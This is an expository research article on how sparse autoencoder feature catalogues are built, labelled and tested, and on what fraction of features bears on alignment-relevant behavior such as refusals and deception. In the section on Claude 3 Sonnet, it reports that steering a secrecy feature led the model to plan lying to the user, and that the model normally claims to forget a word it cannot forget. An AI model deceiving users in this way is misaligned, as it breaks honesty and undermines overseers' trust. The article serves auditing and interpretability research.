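# What fraction of a model's internal features matter for alignment-relevant behavior

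## Feature catalogues and the ways to count what matters

A large language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks activations down into a catalogue of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and it tends to be active on some recognizable kind of text, such as mentions of one city, closing brackets or sarcastic advice. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers use the word "feature" for several different ideas, so some papers call these entries latents instead. A feature is alignment-relevant if it bears on a model's goals, deception, refusals of harmful requests or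 similar conduct.

The share of the catalogue that such features make up matters in practice to an auditor, a person or AI agent who searches a model for flaws. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned to give bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Their SAE had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, tested those experimentally, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehavior. Testing the whole catalogue on their 44 evaluation prompts would have taken about 92 million answers from the model.

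Ten in 2.1 million is roughly 0.0005%, but nobody ran the experiment on the other features, so the ten are not a complete count of those that matter. Even a single feature can account for much of the model's behavior on the prompts where it is active.

### From activations to a catalogue

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers for each token. Individual numbers in the vector seldom have a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions overlap a little and only a few concepts are present at a time. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover those directions.

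It does so in two steps. The encoder computes an activity $f_i$ for each of $m$ features, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$, weighted by their activities, to rebuild the vector. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the formulas are

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

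where $w_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $b^{dec}$ are numbers the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. A feature is therefore either silent or active by some positive amount. Training minimizes the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes feature activity so that few features are active at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. The right-hand term includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, with no gain in sparsity.

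Newer SAEs control sparsity more directly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active features instead of their summed activity. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero.

A catalogue has a width $m$, the number of features in it, and an L0, the number of features active per token. The Qwen Team's SAEs for the open model Qwen3-8B have 65,536 features, sixteen times the 4,096 numbers in each of the model's activation vectors, and at most 100 features (0.15%) are active on any token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on the average token.

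The width of a feature catalogue is an unreliable denominator. About 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature catalogue were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the 1-million-feature catalogue. Wider catalogues also split concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature at the smallest width, two at the middle width and eleven at the largest. The denominator also depends on which layers are counted. The Qwen Team trained a separate SAE for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, which gives some 2.4 million entries for a single model, so an auditor has to say whether "the catalogue" means one layer or all of them.

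Feature catalogues are also incomplete. The reconstructions in Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite a stricter test on GPT-4, in which replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Part of what drives a behavior may be in the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, the difference between the activations and their reconstruction, which a count of catalogued features would miss.

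### Labels and the logit lens

A new feature has a number and a direction but no label. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect passages on which the feature is active, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used ten million tokens of text and gave the labelling model forty 32-token passages per feature. They then tested each label by having another model use it to predict which unseen passages would activate the feature. Writing the labels cost about $200 per million features, or about $400 for a catalogue of two million.

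It is less clear whether the labels can be trusted. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most strongly activating passages fit those passages well but miss much of what else activates the feature, while labels drawn evenly from weak and strong passages can become too vague to mean anything. They also expected short passages to work poorly for features that stay active over long stretches of text. That limit matters here because many of the ten features that Wang and colleagues kept were of this kind, and the particular words that activated them had no obvious link to the concept.

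Labels also often don't distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzed the largest public set of expert human annotations and found that 82.1% of the features shared their description with at least one other feature. Even an accurate label may therefore not be enough for an auditor to identify a particular feature.

The logit lens approaches a feature from the output side. A model's last step multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix $W_U$ to give every word in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The lens applies that last step to the feature's own direction:

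$$\ell(d_i) = W_U^{\top}\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Here LN is the model's final rescaling of the vector. The feature favors the words with the highest scores. For the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues' label, based on passages, was toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships, and the favored words included "killing", "attackers" and "assault". The two descriptions agree in this case. But the lens leaves out every layer between the SAE and the output, so it gives only a guess at the feature's effect.

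### Steering and ablation

Measuring the effect requires changing the feature while the model runs. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write the common interventions as one formula:

$$x' = x + (\tau - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The experimenter picks a target activity $\tau$ for the feature. Ablation sets the activity to zero or to the feature's average, which shows what the model loses without the feature's particular contribution. Steering can raise the activity above its current value, which shows what more of the feature produces, or lower it. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activity, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

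The formula adds a correction to the original vector instead of replacing it with an edited reconstruction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a replacement would also delete the leftover $e$, so the experimenter could not tell the feature's effect from the damage done by poor reconstruction.

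Steering and ablation test different things, and each can mislead. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce a behavior, but not that the model normally produces the behavior that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which an edit changes the answer by activating a previously dormant pathway. Ablation can instead understate a feature's importance. If two features do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both seem unimportant.

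Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found something close to this in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Three features had to do with philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together could replace the content of the same texts with placeholder words in grammatical sentences. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced placeholder text in 6 of 2,400 completions, compared with 7 of 72 for the joint suppression, so the size of the distortion does not explain the effect, or at least not all of it. Testing features one at a time would therefore not have identified any of the three as necessary for writing a recipe.

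### Three tests of relevance

An auditor can count a feature as relevant to a behavior if its label mentions the behavior, if it is active during the behavior, or if changing it changes the behavior. These tests pick out substantially different sets of features.

A feature's label often doesn't match its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well their logit-lens words matched the words that activated them, and on how much steering with them raised the probability of those lens words. Features rarely scored high on both. One early-layer feature was active on the word "primary", but moderate steering had no meaningful effect and strong steering made the model keep repeating "school". The activating words of a late-layer feature for "hair" did not match its lens words at all, yet steering with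 it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

A feature label that looks right may hold only over a limited range of steering strengths. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the Qwen feature labelled as an AI self-disclaimer, disclaimers fell from 87.5% of answers to none at the strongest setting. At a middle setting, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of those Qwen samples were fully coherent, which weakens the evidence, but a similar switch in Gemma-2-2B did not have this problem.

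A feature's activity is also an unreliable guide to its effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Reaching the answer, Sacramento, depends on connecting Bryant to the Lakers and the Lakers to California. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt and the California feature the 97th, though both were among the five with the largest ablation effect. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but they report more generally that the most active features on a prompt often track syntax, punctuation or specific words.

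Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested the gap on a larger scale, with eight sets of multiple-choice questions and two Gemma 3 models. Feature activity predicted when a model would answer wrongly. Intervening on the selected features moved the models' preferences more than intervening on random active ones, but it seldom changed the answer. The direction of the effect was also unstable when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options. They also adapted an earlier method for finding error-related features, and 95.5% of the features it used failed a check meant to rule out dependence on the answer letter, prompt format, topic or similar factors. An auditor who collects the features active in deceptive transcripts likewise risks collecting features that track the transcripts' format.

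Causal tests are therefore preferable for claims about behavior. They also take more work, so researchers use labels, activity or attribution (a gradient-based estimate of effect) to choose which features to test. A count based only on labels is better read as a count of candidate features.

### Three denominators

Suppose the auditor has settled on a test and has a set $R$ of relevant features. There are still three things to divide by. One is the whole catalogue, which gives $|R|/m$. Another is the set $A$ of features active on a particular input, which gives $|R \cap A|/|A|$. The last is effect: if $E_i$ is the size of the change in the output when the auditor ablates feature $i$, the relevant features' share is

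$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R \cap A} E_i}{\sum_{i \in A} E_i}$$

An invented example shows how much these fractions can differ. An SAE has 65,536 features, and steering experiments have shown that 60 of them (0.09%) push the model toward or away from refusing a request. A user asks for something harmful, and the model is about to refuse. On the last token of the prompt, 100 features are active, and ten of them (10%) are among those 60. The auditor ablates each active feature in turn and records how much this reduces the refusal's lead over a helpful answer. The reductions add up to 4.0 points, and 2.0 of those points (50%) come from ablating the ten relevant features.

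| Denominator (invented example) | Numerator and denominator | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 60 of 65,536 features | 0.09% |
| Features active on this prompt | 10 of 100 features | 10% |
| Effect on the answer | 2.0 of 4.0 points | 50% |

All three fractions describe the same model and the same 60 features. Each would also change for reasons unrelated to how the model behaves. If 35% of the catalogue's features were dead and the auditor excluded them, 0.09% would become 0.14%. If a catalogue with twice as many features split every relevant feature in two, the count would rise to 120 and the fraction would stay the same. If it split only the other features, the fraction would halve. On a request for a soup recipe, perhaps none of the 60 would be active, and the 10% would fall to zero.

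The effect share is the most informative of the three measures and the most fragile. It assumes that the effects of separate ablations add up, but the three Qwen features show that they don't always. It also omits the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If that part contributed another 1.0 point of the refusal's lead, the ten features' share would drop from 50% to 40%.

Which denominator to use depends on the task. An auditor can use the catalogue fraction to judge how rare the target features are, and so how much work a blind search would take. Someone reading a single transcript feature by feature can use the active fraction to judge what share of the listed features will be irrelevant. Only the effect share measures how much of the behavior a shortlist accounts for. In the invented case, an auditor who had found all ten active refusal features would still have half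 of the refusal to explain.

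## How much of a catalogue is spelling, single words and syntax

People who browse feature catalogues often find that many entries respond only to a word or a punctuation mark. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), for example, reports anecdotally that a significant proportion of features fire on only one token or a small number of tokens. Measurements so far do not establish that most features are surface features like these. In a random sample from one standard catalogue, about one feature in six followed a meaning or function across different wordings. The rest included surface features and features with no recognizable rule, in unknown proportions.

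### Why rebuilding tokens favors surface detail

SAE training averages reconstruction error over all token positions, so it favors features that remove a lot of error or remove it often, and a feature for a common word does both. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the activation vector for a token in context points in nearly the same direction as the vector for that token alone, in every model and layer tested. It also reports that the most common tokens tend to get their own features while rarer tokens share them, and that pairs of adjacent tokens more often trigger features in later layers.

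A concept like backtracking, which means dropping a plan that has failed and trying another, is harder to capture cheaply, because people can express it in so many ways. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyzed an idealized case. They wrote the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is the part that varies with the phrasing. The varying part is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. They also assumed that the SAE already has a feature for each of the $k$ directions, so that only the sparsity penalty can cause losses. The best sparse code then shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps $a -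 \lambda/2$. The coordinates of the varying part have a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so with enough directions almost all of them disappear.

Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k - 1 = 100$. The cue and the varying part then start with the same average squared length. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75, so it keeps 56% of its squared length. The varying part's coordinates are around 0.1 in size and the cutoff is 0.25, so it keeps about 0.2% of its squared length.

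The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the varying part has no stable direction. If a model had one direction for backtracking in any wording, the penalty would preserve that direction as well as it preserves the one for "wait". So the theorem explains why an SAE would more readily capture a word than a diffuse pattern, but it doesn't show whether models represent reasoning diffusely. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

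Sparsity can also cause single-word features to replace a general spelling feature on some tokens. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that fires on tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires there instead and also represents its first letter. The training objective favors this because it keeps one feature active instead of two. An auditor who trusted the label "starts with S" would not expect the feature to miss "short".

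Some surface features may reveal little about what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on transformers with randomized weights. The SAEs could apparently still learn simple single-token features, and their automatic labels scored about as well as labels for a trained model.

### A random sample from one layer

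Wang, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) made the most direct measurement in *Beyond Token Scale*, which is unrelated to the GPT-4o work described earlier. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 21 of the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. For each feature, they gave a language model ten strongly activating passages, each from a different document, without revealing which SAE the feature came from.

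The judge assigned each feature one of three levels. Level 0 meant that no reusable rule covered at least six of the ten passages. Level 1 meant that a surface rule alone explained at least eight. Level 2 meant that a coherent meaning or function best explained at least six. A feature counted as high-level only if the judge assigned it level 2, found six or more matching passages, and decided that no surface rule was sufficient by itself. The instructions defined surface rules broadly, to include exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, boilerplate, markup, punctuation, local syntax and programming spellings.

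In the standard SAE, 172 of the 1,000 features (17.2%) passed. Allowing for sampling error alone, the share for the whole catalogue is between about 15% and 20%. In a second token-level SAE, trained to give neighboring tokens similar features, 16.8% passed.

The remaining 82.8% can't be read as the share of surface features, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the failures had a surface rule and how many had no rule. A surface rule that explains six or seven passages also fits none of the rubric's three levels. A feature for one city or one person could fail as a named entity even if it followed that entity through many wordings.

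Other work gives some idea of what kinds of features are among the failures, but not how many there are of each kind. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) listed the 80 features in Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activity for each of four parts of speech. The four lists shared about 18% of their features with a catalogue of about 16,000 features, and less with one of 65,000. The shared features don't track a part of speech, but they may still follow a clear rule. A feature for medical text, for example, would fire on both nouns and verbs.

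*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examined which features recur when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start. Those that did not recur ranged from punctuation and formatting triggers to fragments of words, while those that did ranged from single words to higher-level concepts. Some surface features may therefore depend on the particular training run, but an auditor who kept only recurring features would still have many that respond to single words.

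The count also depends on who sorts the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other, and two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. They disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% overall and relabelled 11% of the features it had called semantic. Agreement was lowest for the "other" category, with a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That category is the closest to "no rule", so a breakdown of Wang and colleagues' failures would be quite uncertain even if it were published.

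### What changes when the SAE reads longer spans

Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE that never saw individual tokens. They cut documents into spans of 32 to 512 tokens, averaged the activation vectors in each span,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

and trained the SAE to rebuild the average. In a span of 128 tokens, a word that occurs once contributes 1/128 of the average, while a topic that runs through the whole span contributes at every position. Repeated formatting survives as well, so averaging doesn't remove surface detail altogether.

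Averaging raised the high-level share to 34.8%, from 17.2% for the standard token-level SAE. Both SAEs used the same model, layer, training text, catalogue width and budget of active features. The 17.2% therefore partly reflects the token-level SAE, and an auditor can't take it as the share of Qwen's internal activity that concerns meaning. Even with averaging, about two-thirds of the features did not qualify as high-level.

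*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains autoencoders that learn a persistence value for each feature. Examples from the most persistent 1% of features followed sustained topics, while examples from the least persistent half followed local strings, syntax or recurring templates. These are selected examples, so they illustrate the difference between the groups but don't measure how common these patterns are in either group.

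### Features for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied a much narrower definition to 3.9 million features from six models. They took the 20 tokens that most activated each feature and computed two numbers. The gap compares the highest activation $v_1$ with the next highest $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

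Purity is the fraction of the 20 places filled by the most frequent word and its variants. To count as single-token, a feature needed a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a token that begins a word. One such feature in GPT2-Small fired on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", with a gap of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91.

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features make up 1.48% of features in GPT2-Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The GPT2-Small figure is misleading because they divided the 364 single-token features found across all twelve layers by the 24,576 features of one layer. Dividing by all 294,912 features gives about 0.12%.

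The effect of looser thresholds looks dramatic or modest depending on the same choice:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Must begin a word | Features found in GPT2-Small | Divided by one layer | Divided by all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
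| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The requirement that the token begin a word removes 3,863 of 4,227 features, or 91%. This suits a study of whole words, but fragments such as word endings are surface features too, so the 1.4% that includes them is the better figure here. Even the loosest rule matches only 4.4%. The count also depends on the source data. When Cho and colleagues exported the top tokens again and used ten per feature, the strict rule matched 164 features instead of 364.

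The apparent decline in larger models is doubtful. The 0.47% for all of Gemma-2-2B is lower than the 0.50% the paper gives for its layer 0 alone. That is impossible if both figures use the same rule and the total is a sum over layers. Cho and colleagues treat the trend as descriptive because it rests on three models.

#### Where they are

In GPT2-Small, 331 of the 364 features (91%) were in layer 0, before the model has used much information from the surrounding words. Another 17 were in layer 1, and no later layer had more than four. In Gemma-2-2B, the features seem to be spread across the layers, with no more than 6% in any one layer.

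However, Cho and colleagues used a different detector for Gemma, one that compares a feature's direction with the model's own vectors for each token. A feature passed if its direction matched one token much better than the next-best token, with the cutoff at the 99th percentile for its layer, so at most 1% of the features in any layer could pass. In layers 1 and 2 of Gemma-2-2B, 0.95% and 0.96% did. That ceiling could produce much of the even spread, and it also undermines another result, that six of eight SAEs with different designs had shares between 0.92% and 0.99%. The detector is suitable for picking single-token features to test, but it can't show how common they are.

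The activation-based rule has the opposite problem with LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, where it found almost nothing. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a conversion step that alters the recorded activations. The direction-based detector found 2,872 features in Llama-3.1-8B.

#### What happens without them

Cho and colleagues also ablated single-token features and measured the change in the model's score for the corresponding word. The score fell significantly more than it did when they ablated control features of similar activity in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. These features therefore affect the model's output and are not just by-products of training. But the typical effect could be tiny. The median change was 0.0024 points in Gemma-2-2B with the GemmaScope SAEs, compared with 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B.

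In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as ablating features in the first quarter, but early ablations disrupted the layers that followed more. The effect also depended on the SAE. For the "al" in "et al.", ablating the matching feature at layer 22 lowered the score by 0.38 with one SAE family and by 2.72 with another on the same model. All these experiments measured only the effect on the feature's own word, so they don't show whether removing such features would change a refusal or a lie.

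Spelling features can also be few but often active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes 114 features in a model's final layer that promote or suppress words beginning with a particular character. Of these, 21 fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, making up 20% of the features that did so. Such features would make up a larger share of a list of active features than of the whole catalogue.

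### Features that seem to track reasoning

An auditor is more likely to study a shortlist of features than a random sample. Ma and colleagues used a common method to build shortlists of supposed reasoning features, then tested them. They ran passages of step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text through a model, recorded each feature's highest activation on each passage, and kept the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. Their main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer, each with two reasoning datasets.

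In those fourteen shortlists, between 30% and 78% of the features depended heavily on a few tokens, meaning that 30 tokens accounted for more than half of a feature's total activity. All the shortlisted features had already passed a filter for reasoning, so the share in the whole catalogue could be different. The token-dependent features may still track reasoning, since a true backtracking feature might also be most active on "wait" and "but".

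To separate these possibilities, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active by at least a small standardized amount. The test favored the token explanation, because they tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature. With their threshold for a large effect, the range is 23% to 66%. In separate tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, only 1% to 8% of features showed a large effect.

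They then examined features that token insertion had not activated. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, propose what each feature responded to and try to write two kinds of counterexample, in up to ten rounds per feature. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature above half its recorded maximum. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but activated the feature below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features in the main experiments, or of 117 more from three other models, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic tone.

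This is strong evidence against taking the labels at face value. It is weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features, because the standard was very strict. A feature could activate on reasoning in most natural text and still fail the test, because a language model gets ten rounds to find exceptions. None of the 365 attempts passed, so it is hard to tell how good a feature would have to be to pass. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

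Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that token-level SAEs are part of the problem. They chose one backtracking feature from each catalogue and tested it on passages rewritten to keep the change of plan but drop the usual cue words. The feature from the span-averaging SAE detected 66% of these passages, while the features from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. The test somewhat favored the span-averaging SAE, since the rewriting removed the words that had activated the token-level features, but a usable backtracking feature should still pass it.

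They also scored the SAEs on five kinds of reasoning, averaging how often they detected the reasoning without cue words and how often they correctly did not fire when the cue words appeared without the reasoning. A detector that never fired would score 50%. The standard SAE scored 46.6% and the other token-level SAE 25.9%. SAEs that combined span averaging with predicting a neighboring span scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, modestly better than never firing.

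### Why the shares differ

The same feature can land on either side of the line depending on the definition. Applied to some hypothetical features, the rules would probably give these results:

| What the feature fires on | Single-token under the strict rule? | High-level in the random sample? |
|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan", in any capitalization | Yes | No, a named entity |
| The word ending "-ing" | No, it doesn't begin a word | No, a surface rule |
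| "Let's break down" | No, several words | No, a fixed phrase |
| Unrelated passages | No | No, no rule |
| Plans revised after a setback, in any wording | No | Yes |

Four of the five fail the high-level test, but only one is a single-token feature, so 0.12% and 82.8% can both be accurate. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a third definition that reverses the result. It classes a feature as semantic if the ten words it most promotes are close variants of one another, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". Under Wang and colleagues' rubric, a feature that simply fired on those strings would fail because it detects a programming spelling.

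Token dependence also varies by layer. Ma and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B depended less on particular tokens than features in early or late layers. The first-letter features in one model's final layer and the single-word features in GPT2-Small's layer 0 fit that pattern. But in the trained models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, features became steadily less token-specific with depth, so token dependence may not rise again in the late layers of every model. Wang and colleagues sampled only one layer of one model, so their 17.2% could be quite different in other layers or models.

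The claim that surface features "dominate" a catalogue is therefore plausible but unproven. High-level features were clearly a minority in the layer that Wang and colleagues sampled. Surface features would be a majority there if at least 500 of the 828 failures had a surface rule. That seems likely because the rubric defines a surface rule so broadly, but nobody has reported the number. None of these studies measured what share of a model's refusals or deception comes from surface features, so they don't support the claim for the effect share, the last of the three denominators.

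High-level features are also a poor substitute for alignment-relevant ones. If the 17.2% figure holds across the catalogue, about 11,000 of the 65,536 features are high-level, and most of those could concern medicine, sport or software. An auditor who kept only the high-level features would have about a sixth as many to check, but could miss surface features that matter, since some grammar features also change whether a model refuses.

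## Features labelled as safety-related, and those the catalogue lacks

A more direct way to narrow a catalogue is to look for features whose labels mention deception, weapons or other safety topics. Similar searches have found very different shares. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted 32 safety features among 16,384 (0.2%). *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counted from none to 1,160 among 20,480 (0% to 5.7%) in a single layer of one model, depending on how the SAE was set up. Both papers selected features by the text that activates them, so the features counted are only candidates for affecting the model's behavior.

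### Anthropic's search of Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues had up to 34 million features to search, too many to read individually, so they mostly started from prompts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text about a concept, listed the most active features, and used automatic labels to see roughly what each responded to. If most of these features responded to syntax or single words, they kept only those active on every prompt in a set, and often required them to be inactive on a contrasting set. Claude wrote some of these prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers also looked at features with directions close to those of features they already knew, and used attribution to find features that contribute to refusals.

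"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for treacherous turns, biding one's time, secrecy, manipulation, sycophantic praise, backdoors in code and biological weapons, among others. Many of the passages that activate these features are about people and companies. One passage for treacherous turns describes a business that introduces advertisements once it dominates its market, and several for biding one's time involve characters waiting for revenge.

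Steering with some of these features changed Claude's behavior. Setting the secrecy feature to five times its highest recorded activity made Claude plan on its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, but it normally claims that it has. Raising a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum made Claude repeat the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. The researchers found this feature by checking which features were active just before the answer. A search for "deception" would probably have missed it, because its label is about dilemmas.

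Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of safety-related features. They noted that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety. A model that predicts text from novels and news has to represent deceit however honest its own answers are, so a count of deception labels partly reflects the model's training text. Features labelled as deception can also fail to activate when a model itself lies. The study gives no total for safety-relevant features, so their share can't be calculated from it.

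### Six counts from one layer

In a 2026 conference paper, Weng and colleagues tried to systematically count the safety features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained their SAEs on queries and responses about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To find the relevant features, they built 10,000 pairs of texts by having a language model remove one concept from a query and change as little else as possible. For example, an insult became a plain question about someone's behavior.

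They then computed two numbers for each feature:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum Q_C}{\sum Q_C + \sum Q_D} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum Q_C}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs for the concept, $Q_C$ is 1 if the feature fires on the original query, and $Q_D$ is 1 if it fires on the rewritten one. A feature passed if its precision was above 0.75 and its recall above 0.2. Another language model then labelled the features that passed.

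The filter is fairly lenient. A feature that fired on 24% of the originals and 7% of the rewrites would pass, with a precision of 0.77. That precision depends on half of the texts in the test containing the concept. If only one query in a hundred contained it, and the feature fired at the same rates, about 3% of its activations would be correct.

The six SAEs in the comparison all read layer 17, and each had 20,480 features. Five read the output of the layer's MLP, the block that computes an update to the activations. The sixth read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its update.

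| SAE reads | Active features per token | Safety features | Share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 366 | 1.8% |
| MLP output | 200 | 1,160 | 5.7% |
| MLP output | 500 | 775 | 3.8% |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 264 | 1.3% |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Residual stream | 200 | 505 | 2.5% |

The model is the same in every row, so none of this variation comes from differences in how much the model represents about safety. The SAE with 2,000 active features per token had no safety features, but an auditor choosing by reconstruction accuracy would have picked it because it rebuilt the activations most accurately. Its input vectors have only 2,048 numbers, so using 2,000 features per token puts little pressure on any of them to specialize.

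Weng and colleagues' full release has 1,758 safety features. They name five layers but don't say how many features those layers have in total. If each layer has one SAE of 20,480 features, the safety features make up 1.7% of the total.

These features concern topics in the text more than the model's own conduct. Weng and colleagues leave for future work deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Some of the features also respond to surface patterns in the text. One in layer 17 responds to number codes such as 69 and 91 and to web-address patterns common on Chinese adult sites. It could help filter content, but it reveals little about the model's goals. The team steered the model with only a subset of the features and describes those results as preliminary.

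### A smaller count in a reward model

Shi and colleagues studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give high-scoring answers. They made theirs from two small Llama 3.2 models, using about 102,000 pairs of responses with one marked as preferable in each pair. They trained the SAE on 100 million tokens of general text and then on safety data, using only the last token of each sentence.

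For each feature, they added up its activity on all the chosen responses, $h_i^+$, and on all the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed a contrast score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Without $C$, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 and one with totals of 3 and 1 would both score 0.5. If $C$ is 200, the first scores 0.33 and the second about 0.01.

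GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 rated 5, out of 16,384 features in total. The full count is probably higher, because GPT-4o didn't rate the rest for this count. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o rated 100 random features lower on average, but their ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale.

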